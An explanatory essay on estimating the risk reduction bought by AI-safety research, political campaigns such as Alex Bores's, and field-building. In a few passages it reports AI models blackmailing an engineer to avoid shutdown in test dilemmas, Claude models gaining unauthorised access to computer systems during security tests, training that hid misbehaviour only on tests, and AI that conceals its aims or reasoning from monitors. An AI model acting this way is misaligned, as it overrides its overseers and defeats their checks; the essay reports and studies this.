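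In the model, spending nothing is best when the risk is below a certain level. With the other inputs at their main-case values, that level is between a quarter and a third of a percentage point over the decade. In 10 million simulations that drew the risk evenly from 0% to 2% and varied the other inputs, Jones found an average best share of 8.1%, but spending nothing was best in a third of the runs. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and spending nothing was best in only 13% of runs.

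A foundation can't spend nearly this much. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion, and even Coefficient Giving's yearly grants for AI safety are a tiny fraction of that. A foundation that raises its estimate of the risk would mostly move money from other causes to AI, or fund more of the projects already on its list.

### A forecast that was 33 times too low

*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem Hassan, 2026) shows what happens when the estimated level of risk is badly wrong. Hassan, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was choosing between safety research and starting companies and donating the profits. To compare the two, Hassan built a calculator that converts a safety career into an equivalent donation to GiveWell's recommended charities.

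The calculator assumes 3.6 working years before artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any job) arrives. A beginner produces less than an experienced researcher, so those years count as about 1.7 years of standard research, compared with roughly 15,000 for the whole field. Hassan assumes that each doubling of the field's research removes 5% of the risk, and that 30% of the beginner's work wouldn't have happened otherwise. About 90 billion people are at stake, counting future generations weighted by their chance of existing. The result was $13.6 million for the whole career, or $5.1 million a year in donations, because donations to global health do less good if AI soon either ends poverty or kills the people they saved.

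Hassan put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.75% and attributed the figure to Samotsvety. In May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that the group's real estimate was 25%, and that 0.75% was lower than any member's forecast. Hassan couldn't say where the number came from, but had used the language model Claude to find sources and probably hadn't checked it. The article now carries a correction, and Hassan endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

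Career impact in the calculator is proportional to the risk, so the correct forecast raises it from $13.6 million to about $450 million, and raises the matching donation from $5.1 million to about $170 million a year. This doesn't change Hassan's decision. Very few people can give away even $5.1 million a year, so research already ranked above donating with the mistaken number. It would also rank higher with the superforecasters' 0.38%, which makes the matching donation about $2.5 million a year.

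The level of risk does change the decision for a successful founder who could donate $20 million a year. If the risk is 0.75%, the founder should keep the company and donate. If it is 25%, the founder should switch to safety research, at least if the only alternative is giving to global health. If the founder would donate to AI safety instead, the level of risk again doesn't affect the choice, because raising it from 0.75% to 25% makes both the donation and the career 33 times as valuable.

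The error could also have changed a comparison with other dangers. Hassan was considering a version of the calculator that would cover pandemics and nuclear war, and suggested acting on its results only when one cause came out about five times ahead. That margin is sensible for ordinary uncertainty, but it is too small to allow for an input that is wrong by a factor of 33.

The corrected forecast also makes Hassan's remaining assumptions easier to compare with other models. At $4,000 a life, $13.6 million is 3,400 lives, so the original calculation implies that the career lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.04 in a million. The correction raises this to 1.3 in a million. In the microdooms model, one more person in a field of 1,100 lowers the probability by 16 in a million (16 microdooms). After the correction, doubling the field lowers the risk by 1.25 percentage points in Hassan's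 model (5% of a 25% risk), close to the 1.2 points assumed in the microdooms model. Most of the remaining gap comes from Hassan's assumptions that the newcomer has a short career, produces less than average and partly replaces someone else.

Correcting the estimated level of risk cannot show whether a career helps or harms. Yudkowsky commented that making the effect positive is the hard part, because even useless research distracts people and exaggerated results give false hope. Michael Dickens thought that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell, and that nobody should enter the field without a theory of how to avoid repeating this. Hassan suggested modelling a 90% chance that each doubling of the field removes 10% of the risk and a 10% chance that it adds 10%, which gives an average reduction of 8%. If a career is more likely to increase the risk by a given percentage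 than to reduce it by that percentage, raising the forecast from 0.75% to 25% makes the expected harm 33 times as large.

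## How much technical research lowers the risk

Hassan's calculator and the microdooms model both start with the whole field and derive an estimate for one person. A funder considering a single research proposal can also start there and follow the steps by which the research might prevent a catastrophe. The problem has to be real, the approach has to be able to solve it, the solution has to arrive in time, and AI developers have to use it. The project gets no credit if someone else would have found the same solution anyway.

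### Five links in a chain

A hypothetical team of ten people asks for $5 million, or $100,000 per person per year, to spend five years looking for a way to train AI models to stay honest even in situations their developers never foresaw. For each link, the table gives a middle guess, plus a low and a high guess that a sensible person might defend. The last column shows how much the risk falls when that link moves from its low guess to its high one and the others stay at their middle guesses.

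| Link | Low | Middle | High | Basis points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest AI would otherwise cause a catastrophe | 3% | 10% | 30% | 0.3 to 3 |
| The approach can solve the problem | 0.2% | 2% | 20% | 0.1 to 10 |
| The solution arrives in time | 25% | 50% | 75% | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Developers use it | 25% | 50% | 75% | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Nobody else would have found it | 2% | 20% | 60% | 0.1 to 3 |

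The middle guesses multiply to 0.01%, so the project lowers the risk by one basis point for $5 million. Doubling any link doubles the result, so the most uncertain links affect the estimate most. Guesses vary by a factor of 100 for whether the approach can solve the problem, and by a factor of 30 for the chance that nobody else would have found the solution. These two links matter even more when a funder compares two projects on the same problem, because the first link cancels. The project lowers the risk by less than a thousandth of a basis point if all five links are low, and by about 200 basis points if all five are high.

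Multiplying the middle guesses can also give the wrong answer when the links depend on each other. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it's easy, the approach has a 3.6% chance of working, and there is a 4% chance that nobody else would have solved the problem. If it's hard, those chances are 0.4% and 36%. The averages are still 2% and 20%, as in the table, but the project removes only 0.36 basis points, at about $14 million per basis point. The table's last link should have been the chance that nobody else finds the solution *given that this approach works*, which is 7.2% rather than 20%. This mistake is easy to make because the approaches most likely to succeed are often the ones other people would think of.

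### The per-doubling shortcut

The alternative is to replace the whole chain with one number, the share of the remaining risk that each doubling of research removes. Call that share *d*, and let *Q* be the number of research years the field has done. One more year increases the total by 1/*Q*, which is about 1.44/*Q* of a doubling, so:

fall in risk from one more research year ≈ risk × *d* × 1.44 ÷ *Q*

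With a risk of 10%, 15,000 research years and a *d* of 5%, each extra year removes about half a microdoom. The invented team's 50 years would remove roughly a quarter of a basis point, at $21 million per basis point. With a *d* of 10%, they would remove half a basis point. That is fairly close to the answer from the chain, but the agreement is less reassuring because the numbers in the chain are invented.

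The usual range for *d*, 5% to 10%, comes from a comment in a 2022 online discussion. Someone had estimated the value of an AI safety career by dividing a 10% chance that the field averts disaster by the number of people in the field. The commenter pointed out that this gives the average effect rather than the marginal one, and suggested spreading the field's chance of success over a number of doublings. The commenter said the results would be similar but a bit smaller if a doubling were worth 5% to 10%, but gave no evidence that it was. Hazem Hassan made 5% the default in the calculator, while saying that nobody had measured the figure and that it had to be made up for now.

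The commenter proposed a constant percentage only "over some range", and people who reuse the figure should keep that condition. Going from one research year to 15,000 takes almost 14 doublings. If each doubling removed 5% of the remaining risk, the field would already have cut the risk in half. If each removed 10%, it would have cut the risk by more than three-quarters. Even at the 5% rate, someone who puts the risk at 10% today would have to believe that it would be about 20% without the research. That reduction is twice as large as the one NunoSempere rules out.

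Nobody has a good way to measure *d*. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, and *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (Anthropic, 2026) calls measuring its success “enormously challenging”. Researchers can measure how often a model fails in particular ways, such as by lying or flattering the user. But nobody knows how much a 50% fall in lying on a test lowers the probability of catastrophe, if at all.

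### Why the risk from current models is low

Evidence from 2026 bears on some of the links but doesn't quantify any of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers didn't intend. It based this on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably prevent most of the harm that misaligned models might attempt.

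METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

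If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, a funder can't judge safety research by the lack of a catastrophe so far, because the research hasn't yet been needed to prevent one. Suppose current models have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and a 10% chance of causing one if they are able. Research that halves the 10% lowers the risk by 0.005 percentage points. Once models are certain to be able to cause a catastrophe, the same research lowers the risk by five percentage points, a thousand times as much. Nearly all the value of alignment research therefore depends on whether it still works on much more capable models.

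In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about later ones. A funder who shares this view would keep their estimate for the first link high, however well today's models behave.

### Whether alignment training carries over

Developers can't train a model on everything it will encounter, so what it learns in training has to carry over to new situations. The most encouraging result comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested Anthropic's Claude models on fictional dilemmas where a model could reach its goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

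Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1%.

Then they trained the model on examples quite different from the test. In these, a user facing a dilemma asks for advice, and the AI gives a thoughtful answer without having to act itself. This worked as well as the best training on test-like cases and needed only 1/28 as much text. The model also did better on a separate automated audit of its behaviour. Training on test-like cases had improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour on other audits. That is dangerous because developers may think they have fixed a problem when they have only hidden it.

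Anthropic had made this mistake with a real product, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It trained the model on dilemmas like those in the test, and the model almost stopped blackmailing people in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found another way to influence what carries over. They trained models on documents about how an AI should behave before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents. Developers can use this to steer a model, but it also means that good examples alone don't determine which values a model learns.

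Both results make it more likely that alignment training can eventually solve the problem. How much more likely is uncertain, because Kutasov and colleagues mostly experimented on older models, and no fictional blackmail test can show how a far more capable system would behave. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally, Lindsey said alignment training “often generalizes poorly” and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

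The two accounts are compatible, because some training can carry over well even if most of it doesn't. But Anthropic's experience in the summer of 2026 fits Lindsey's account better. During security tests, Claude models gained access to real computer systems without permission. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blames poor operational security and also two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had been using the improved training methods since Opus 4.5, several models earlier. (It had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, so the incidents don't show how well those safeguards work.)

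A funder can use this evidence to make a rough adjustment. Suppose the funder gives the invented team's approach a 2% chance of working, and thinks the results from Kutasov and colleagues were twice as likely if such approaches can work as if they can't. The chance rises to just under 4%, and the project removes almost two basis points of risk. If the funder also thinks Lindsey's account was half as likely if such approaches can work as if they can't, the chance returns to 2%. These adjustments are small compared with the range in the table, where the same probability runs from 0.2% to 20%.

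### Time and adoption

The hypothetical project takes five years, and AI development has sped up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models available in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. If dangerous systems were six years away at the old pace, they would be three years away at double the pace, and a five-year project would finish too late.

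Research teams have responded by choosing work that could be useful sooner. Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of neural networks, but now puts more effort into research that could help within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made by December 2025. Both changes suggest that people who know the more ambitious research well think its results might come too late, but neither shows that the research would have failed.

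AI can also speed up safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures in other models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents succeeded on all ten, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't help.

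This makes useful results more likely to arrive in time, but also makes it more likely that someone would have found them anyway. A foundation that funds people to reduce a failure that a benchmark already measures may be paying for work that AI agents will soon do for much less. But Chen and colleagues chose these failures because success was easy to measure. Many of the most important problems, such as getting a model to reveal everything it knows, have no such benchmark, and agents may do much worse on them.

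Adoption is the easiest link to observe. Anthropic used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in its own training, so a result can move quickly from experiment to product when the developer wants it. But a developer that wants a result that much might well have paid for the research without donors' help.

### Work that companies would pay for anyway

This doubt is the basis of a general argument, made in September 2026, for "equilibrium analysis". AI companies have commercial reasons to make their models safer, since a model that harms customers damages the brand and invites lawsuits and new laws. A company will therefore spend on safety until another dollar there would earn no more than another dollar spent on making its models more capable. If someone outside the company does some of that safety work for free, the company can do less of it.

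Suppose a company would pay for 100 safety projects, and donors pay for ten of them. The company then pays for the other 90, so the total is still 100, and the company can spend the money it saved on something else, quite possibly on developing AI faster. This effect belongs in the last link of the chain. If a company would have done 95% of the hypothetical team's work itself, that link falls from 20% to 5%, and the project lowers the probability of catastrophe by a quarter of a basis point instead of one.

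Beyond displacement, the argument is that making accidents rarer may achieve nothing lasting, because it removes the reason for later safety work. On this view, accidents and near misses frighten companies and governments into spending more on safety. The spending reduces accidents, the fear fades, and spending falls again. Safety work could even do harm if it prevents an accident that would have led to a treaty.

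Suppose a project directly lowers the risk by one basis point and also makes a serious but contained accident one percentage point less likely. If the accident would have led to measures that lower the risk by two percentage points, making it less likely adds two basis points of risk on average, and the project does more harm than good. If those measures would have lowered the risk by only half a percentage point, the project still lowers the risk overall. Bostrom has made a similar point about disasters in general: small ones can lead people to build better defences against large ones, though he considers it unclear whether medium-sized ones help or hurt.

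There is some evidence that AI developers adjust their safety work in response to incidents. Anthropic announced changes to its alignment and security work within about a month of reporting the first incidents, although it had already described both of its alignment problems in documents accompanying earlier models.

The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that companies fund safety only as far as it is profitable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has listed steps he says cost the company a lot, including support for state AI laws when that was politically risky and strict filters against biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that they were costly, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. A company that spends more on safety than is profitable might not cut its own spending by a full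 dollar for every dollar donors add.

The case for equilibrium analysis comes with several concessions. One is that careful counterfactual reasoning would reach the same conclusions, and that most people just consider too narrow a counterfactual. Another is that safety work inside companies is better done by people who care about catastrophe than by people trying to look good on a test, who might cover up a problem instead of solving it. Displacement also probably does little to speed up the race, because safety budgets are small. And preventing accidents may be only slightly harmful, since without that work, smaller accidents might have come earlier and prompted the same precautions.

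The thermostat works through accidents that people survive and learn from, so it stops working once AI systems are capable enough to take over. Even before then, it may respond late or too weakly. It also responds only to danger people can see, so an AI that hides its aims would cause no alarm.

The argument counts most against work that makes current products better behaved. It hardly applies to research that companies have no commercial reason to fund, such as alignment methods meant only for much more capable systems or ways to verify that countries are keeping to a treaty. It also favours spending on lobbying. But the research companies are least likely to fund is often the least likely to succeed. If the invented team switched to an approach that no company would fund, its last link might rise from 20% to 60%, but it would gain nothing if the chance of the approach working fell from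 2% to less than 0.7%.

### When safety research raises the risk

All five links are probabilities, so their product can never be negative, and a funder who relies on the chain alone will never find that a project does harm. Yudkowsky, who warned about distraction and false hope, thinks even a neutral effect is rare. Researchers have reasons to exaggerate because their jobs and reputations depend on people thinking well of the field, and officials who hear good news may put off stricter measures.

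Dickens complains that safety research has made AI easier to sell, and that the extra revenue pays for faster development. He thinks researchers should have done more theoretical work, which doesn't directly help anyone sell a product. He also suspects, with less confidence, that research on current models crowds out work on aligning superintelligent ones.

Bringing dangerous AI forward even slightly can cancel a project's benefit. Hassan cites a 2025 count of about 600 full-time technical researchers in the field, who together do 50 research years' work every month. The invented team would do 50 research years in total. If its results brought dangerous AI forward by more than a month, the field would lose more research time than the team had added. This comparison assumes that the team's research is of average quality, but it doesn't depend on the per-doubling figure, which applies equally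 to the work gained and the work lost. In a larger field, a shorter acceleration would cancel the benefit, because more work would be lost each month.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, includes the possibility of harm in its model for comparing projects. In the comments on Hassan's article, Mo Putera gives the model's default settings for a small project on AI misalignment. The project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect. If it has an effect, the chance is 70% that the effect is good and 30% that it is bad, so overall the project has a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm. Users can change all of these settings.

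If the good and bad effects are equally large, the possibility of harm cancels about 43% of the project's expected benefit. A funder who considers causing a catastrophe more than 2.3 times as bad as failing to prevent one should reject the project. Putera thinks the exact defaults matter less than finding out whether a project helps or harms, and Dickens wants people to find that out before they adjust any numbers in a model.

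## How much policy and political work lowers the risk

Research lowers the risk only if AI developers use the results, and a law can require them to. Companies are also less likely to have done the same work anyway, which is the main worry about paying for research that makes their products safer. The usual estimate for policy work multiplies two numbers:

fall in risk = chance that the effort changes a decision × fall in risk if the decision changes

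Polls, past turnout and spending records give some evidence about the chance of changing a decision. There is almost no evidence about how much a given law or politician would lower the risk of catastrophe, so estimates of that effect are nearly all judgement.

### The price of a percentage point

One of the most detailed public estimates concerns Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who announced in October 2025 that he was running for Congress in Manhattan. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill that required developers of the most expensive AI models to report safety incidents, follow a safety plan and hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Eric Neyman, who assesses donation opportunities for making AI go well, urged AI safety donors to support Bores and published his calculation.

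The district is so Democratic that whoever wins the Democratic primary wins the seat. Neyman expected about 90,000 people to vote in the primary, and a rough statistical model gave a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes, so 1,000 more votes for him would raise his chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points. Neyman guessed that each extra vote would cost $300 in advertising, for a total of $300,000, or about $190,000 per percentage point.

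The estimate of $300 a vote is the least reliable of these inputs. Neyman started from a rule of thumb of $100 a vote in a quiet primary, admitted that he had no good source for it, and tripled it because this race would be well funded and New York advertising is expensive.

Besides paying for advertising, early donations help a candidate win endorsements, because politicians and unions prefer to endorse someone who looks able to win. Neyman counted money given on the day of the announcement as 2.5 times as valuable as money given in 2026, and money given later in 2025 as twice as valuable. He then raised his estimated cost per percentage point by about a tenth, because a well-funded Bores campaign might provoke more spending by a hostile super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums but can't coordinate with candidates). His final estimates were $85,000 per percentage point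 on the first day and $105,000 for the rest of 2025. His 50% confidence interval for the first-day estimate ran from about $40,000 to $170,000.

### What a win would be worth

Neyman thought the risk of existential catastrophe would be five percentage points lower if the US government's decisions on AI were generally wise than if they were generally unwise. He gave Congress a tenth of the weight in those decisions and guessed that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. Then he doubled the result, because Bores might do as much good outside Congress, for example as a cabinet secretary:

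5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or two basis points

At $85,000 per percentage point, a whole win would cost $8.5 million, and a basis point of risk reduction would cost $4.25 million. At the later price of $105,000, a basis point would cost $5.25 million. The $8.5 million figure only extrapolates from the price per point of a small donation, and nobody could have bought a certain win for that amount. One commenter rounded the range to $4–5 million per basis point and thought it looked fantastic compared with the $100 million that others had called a good bet.

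Neyman thought one member of Congress could matter this much for several reasons. The federal budget is about $7 trillion a year, and a representative whose top priority was AI safety might get $1 billion of it for the field. Bores might also be the only member with real expertise when Congress wrote a major AI law. If Bores won, Neyman gave him a 4% chance of becoming a senator and a 4% chance of reaching the cabinet.

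These are reasons to expect a positive effect, but we can't tell from them whether Congress would become 2% or 0.2% better. If each of the four numbers in the multiplication is double its true value, the cost is sixteen times higher, at $68 million per basis point. Neyman gave a range for the cost of a percentage point but not for the value of a win, which is much more uncertain.

The five-percentage-point reduction also depends on how high the risk is to begin with. Neyman puts the chance of AI takeover at 25%, so five points is about a fifth of that risk. Superforecasters in 2022 put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%. If wise government would remove a fifth of that instead, each basis point of risk reduction would cost about $280 million rather than $4.25 million.

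Neyman also compared donating to the campaign with donating to research, without using a probability of catastrophe. He expected a win to bring in about $50 million a year of extra money for technical research on existential risk, or $100 million over a two-year term. He thought government grants would be worse than the research donors could fund themselves. But if a win costs $8.5 million, donating to Bores beats donating to research as long as a government dollar does at least 8.5% as much good as a donor's. The $50 million is as much of a guess as the two basis points.

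### Whether Bores would help

One critic accepted that Bores cared about safety but doubted that he would back strong enough measures. Bores had praised a California safety law for helping to win the AI race, and had called being pro-safety “the pro-innovation position”. The critic thought humanity's best hope was a ban on developing the most advanced AI until someone could make it safe. The critic argued that an average Democrat might accept a ban if political opinion shifted, but someone committed to innovation might resist it. The critic therefore expected Bores to make moderate rules more likely and strong ones less likely, and couldn't tell which effect was larger.

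One reply was that safety rules can help innovation, because companies racing each other may cause a disaster that ruins the whole industry, as Chernobyl did to nuclear power. The critic also acknowledged that politicians are under pressure to say such things. Still, the objection bears on whether electing Bores would lower the risk at all. Suppose there is an 80% chance that only moderate rules are ever possible, and Bores lowers the risk by three basis points in that case. His election would do harm on average only if he raised the risk by more than 12 basis points in the other 20% of cases. That seems unlikely for one member of Congress, but anyone who thinks only a ban can work would also dispute the three basis points.

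### Good futures as well as survival

In December 2025 Neyman thought a donation to Bores that month would do about 25 times as much good as one to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety. If a donor cared only about preventing AI takeover, he thought it would do only around 10 times as much.

The gap comes from his view of what happens if humanity avoids a takeover. Neyman thinks that even then the future has only a 20% chance of going extremely well, and that a merely good future has comparatively little value. With a 75% chance of no takeover, the value of a project is proportional to:

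0.2 × rise in the chance of no takeover + 0.75 × rise in the chance of an excellent future if there is no takeover

So raising the chance of an excellent future by one percentage point is worth nearly four times as much as lowering the chance of takeover by one point. Neyman thought Bores was unusually competent and honest, which would help with both goals. If the fund's grants work only by preventing takeover, 60% of the good Neyman expects from Bores comes from making the future better in other ways. A ranking by catastrophe risk would leave most of that out, unless it counted a mediocre future as a catastrophe.

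Someone who thinks takeover is 90% likely would replace the 0.75 with 0.1, and preventing takeover would then matter more. One reader objected to Neyman that an excellent future can't serve as a common measure because people disagree too much about what one is, while nearly everyone wants to avoid dying.

### The 2026 update and the result

By April 2026 Neyman had raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20% to 30%. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026), he estimated that $3,500 would bring in about five votes and raise Bores's chance by a little over 0.01 percentage points. This is roughly $350,000 per percentage point, about four times the cost on the first day.

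| When the donor gives | Cost per percentage point | Cost per basis point, if a win is worth two |
|---|---|---|
| First day, October 2025 | $85,000 | $4.25 million |
| Rest of 2025 | $105,000 | $5.25 million |
| April 2026 | About $350,000 | About $17.5 million |

The early-money bonus had disappeared, as Neyman had expected. The race also looked closer, which made each vote about 1.5 times as valuable, but the campaigns had received so much money that he cut his estimate of a dollar's effect by a factor of 2.5.

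Much of that money came from Leading the Future, a super PAC whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Neyman thought its main aim was to frighten other politicians away from AI safety by taking credit for Bores's defeat, which was already likely. Neyman believed the attacks had helped Bores by getting him favourable press coverage, but had also heard that advisers were already warning members of Congress not to support safety rules. A win for Bores would weaken that threat, so Neyman now valued it more than he had in October. He didn't say how much more, but a win would have to be worth about eight basis points, instead of two, to bring the price back to $4.25 million.

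Leading the Future eventually spent $7.6 million against Bores, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Neyman's October calculation had assumed about $2 million if the group made a serious effort. Groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million supporting Bores. Leading the Future says it favours AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead.

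Bores lost the June 23 primary to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, by 4,303 votes (34.9% to 38.9%). Lasher had support from the retiring congressman, the governor and much of the local political establishment (Strauss 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*), so AI money isn't the only possible explanation for the result.

The defeat is very weak evidence against Neyman's 30% estimate. If we had thought the true chance of winning was equally likely to be 30% or 10%, the loss should lower our probability that it was 30% from 50% to 44%, because a loss would be 70% likely in the first case and 90% likely in the second. Testing someone's election forecasts properly takes dozens of races.

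In October Neyman guessed that Lasher would get 35% of the vote and Bores 25%. Lasher did finish ahead of Bores, but by less than Neyman expected. At Neyman's April price of $700 a vote, closing the gap would have cost about $3 million, nearly as much as the campaign had raised by early June. But nobody knows how many votes either side's money moved, because we can't observe the same election without that spending.

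People also couldn't use the election result to test the estimate of two basis points. Even if Bores had won, they could have watched him vote and write bills, but they couldn't have measured how much he changed the probability of catastrophe.

The defeat may have done harm if it made other politicians more afraid of Leading the Future. That possibility makes donating to an existing campaign more valuable, because the donation also lowers the chance of a harmful loss. But it is a reason against starting a new one. Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of winning, and a win would lower risk by two basis points. The campaign then does more harm than good on average if a loss would raise risk by more than half a basis point.

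### Asking forecasters about safeguards

A funder could ask a group of experts to estimate a policy's effect instead of relying on one donor's judgement. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants first gave a baseline, then said how it would change if AI reached certain levels of skill. Finally, they estimated the risk with and without safeguards, assuming that AI had enabled many non-experts to make live influenza virus.

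| Scenario | Median expert estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* examined safeguards with two main parts. AI companies would keep the files of their most advanced models private and stop users from tricking the models into giving dangerous help. Governments would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The paper forecasts that together these would cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points, almost 90% of the increase caused by AI.

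This design isolates a policy's effect better than asking for an overall P(doom), because the experts imagined the same AI abilities in both cases. But they assumed the safeguards were in place. A funder would still need to estimate the chance that a campaign could get them adopted, and how much of the 0.85 points comes from any one safeguard.

It would also need the probability that such an epidemic ends in existential catastrophe. If that probability were one in 100, the safeguards would remove 0.85 basis points of existential risk a year. If it were one in 10,000, they would remove less than a hundredth of a basis point.

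The experts had trouble even with the forecasts that others could check. Most of them thought AI wouldn't match the virologists on a test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Later, a randomised trial measured how much AI helps people with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results better than experts did, and that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. Forecasters therefore seem to have overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory.

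### Whether advocacy is neglected

Michael Dickens argued in a 2025 review for Rethink Priorities that donors should put more money into persuading governments to adopt safety policies. He estimated that this work gets less than a tenth as much money as research. He also cited an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that three people research AI governance for every one who advocates for a policy. Dickens spent three months on the review and had no background in policy.

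If advocacy has a tenth of research's money and returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar does more good in advocacy as long as doubling advocacy would achieve more than a tenth as much as doubling research. Dickens thinks doubling advocacy might achieve more than doubling research. He thinks researchers are nowhere near solving alignment, whereas California's legislature passed SB 1047, a strong safety bill that failed only because the governor vetoed it. He also thinks policy research takes too long to have an effect if transformative AI is only a few years away.

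Counting only the money spent in support of safety laws can be misleading, because companies also pay people to oppose them. Suppose a law's chance of passing equals its supporters' share of all the money spent for and against it, and supporters spend $10 million. If opponents also spend $10 million, another $1 million from supporters raises the chance from 50% to 52.4%. If opponents spend $100 million, it raises the chance only from 9.1% to 9.9%. Research has no organised opponent of this kind. Advocacy may also be less neglected now than when Dickens wrote, since pro-Bores groups put more than $10 million into a single primary.

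Advocacy can also backfire. Dickens believes some already has, because telling people how important AI would be encouraged them to build it. He thinks advocates should stress the danger instead. His earlier research found that peaceful protests tend to increase public support, and he reasons that milder forms of advocacy are unlikely to do worse, though he has no direct evidence for this. Some people he respects think advocacy backfires by default, which still worries him.

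Legislators may also pass a weak law, or one that the industry has shaped to suit itself. The RAISE Act became law in a weaker form than the one Bores first got through the legislature, so an estimate of its effect based on the original bill would be too high. Dickens answers that legislators can strengthen a law later, as they did with environmental protection. His brief look at historical cases suggested that weak rules lead to strong ones more often than not, but he also found cases where they didn't.

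A weak law's effect on the chance of passing a stronger one can matter more than what the weak law does directly. Suppose a weak law removes 0.2 basis points of risk and a strong one would remove five. If the weak law makes the strong one 10 percentage points more likely, it lowers the risk by 0.7 basis points in total. If it makes the strong law 10 points less likely because legislators feel they have dealt with AI, it raises the risk by 0.3 basis points.

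### Who can give, and how much

Election law limits how much donors can use a cheap opportunity. Only American citizens and permanent residents could give to Bores, so foundations could not, and each person could give at most $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election. Raising his chance of winning by one percentage point on the first day therefore took at least 13 people. A large donor can fund a super PAC instead, but Neyman guessed that super PAC spending was about a quarter as effective as early donations. At that rate, a basis point costs $17 million rather than $4.25 million.

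Donations are also public, and Neyman warned that they could keep people from getting jobs in the federal government. He tried to measure this harm in the same unit as the benefit. He thought a $7,000 donation on the first day would raise Bores's chance of winning by nearly 0.1 percentage points, and that a habit of giving to the best such candidates was worth about 0.2 points. He estimated a 50% chance of an administration that would hold donations against applicants, and a 20% chance that such an administration would turn down a technical researcher for that reason. The expected harm is then 10% times the chance that the researcher will want a government job, times the good they would do there as a share of the good Bores would do in Congress.

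For a technical researcher who has a 10% chance of wanting a government job and would do 3% as much good in it as Bores, the career risk from donating amounts to 0.03 points, so donating is clearly worthwhile. Policy researchers are more likely to want government jobs, and Neyman thought they were twice as likely to lose one over a donation, so he considered it a close call for many of them. Some commenters thought he was too worried, saying that employers rarely look up donations. Another replied that people in government had confirmed that the administration was checking.

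## How field-building and hiring are converted into risk reduction

Research and political campaigns both need people to do them, and field-building programmes try to supply those people. To convert such a programme into risk reduction, an evaluator multiplies six numbers:

fall in risk = people reached × share who change career because of the programme × years worked × quality × relevance × fall in risk per year of average research

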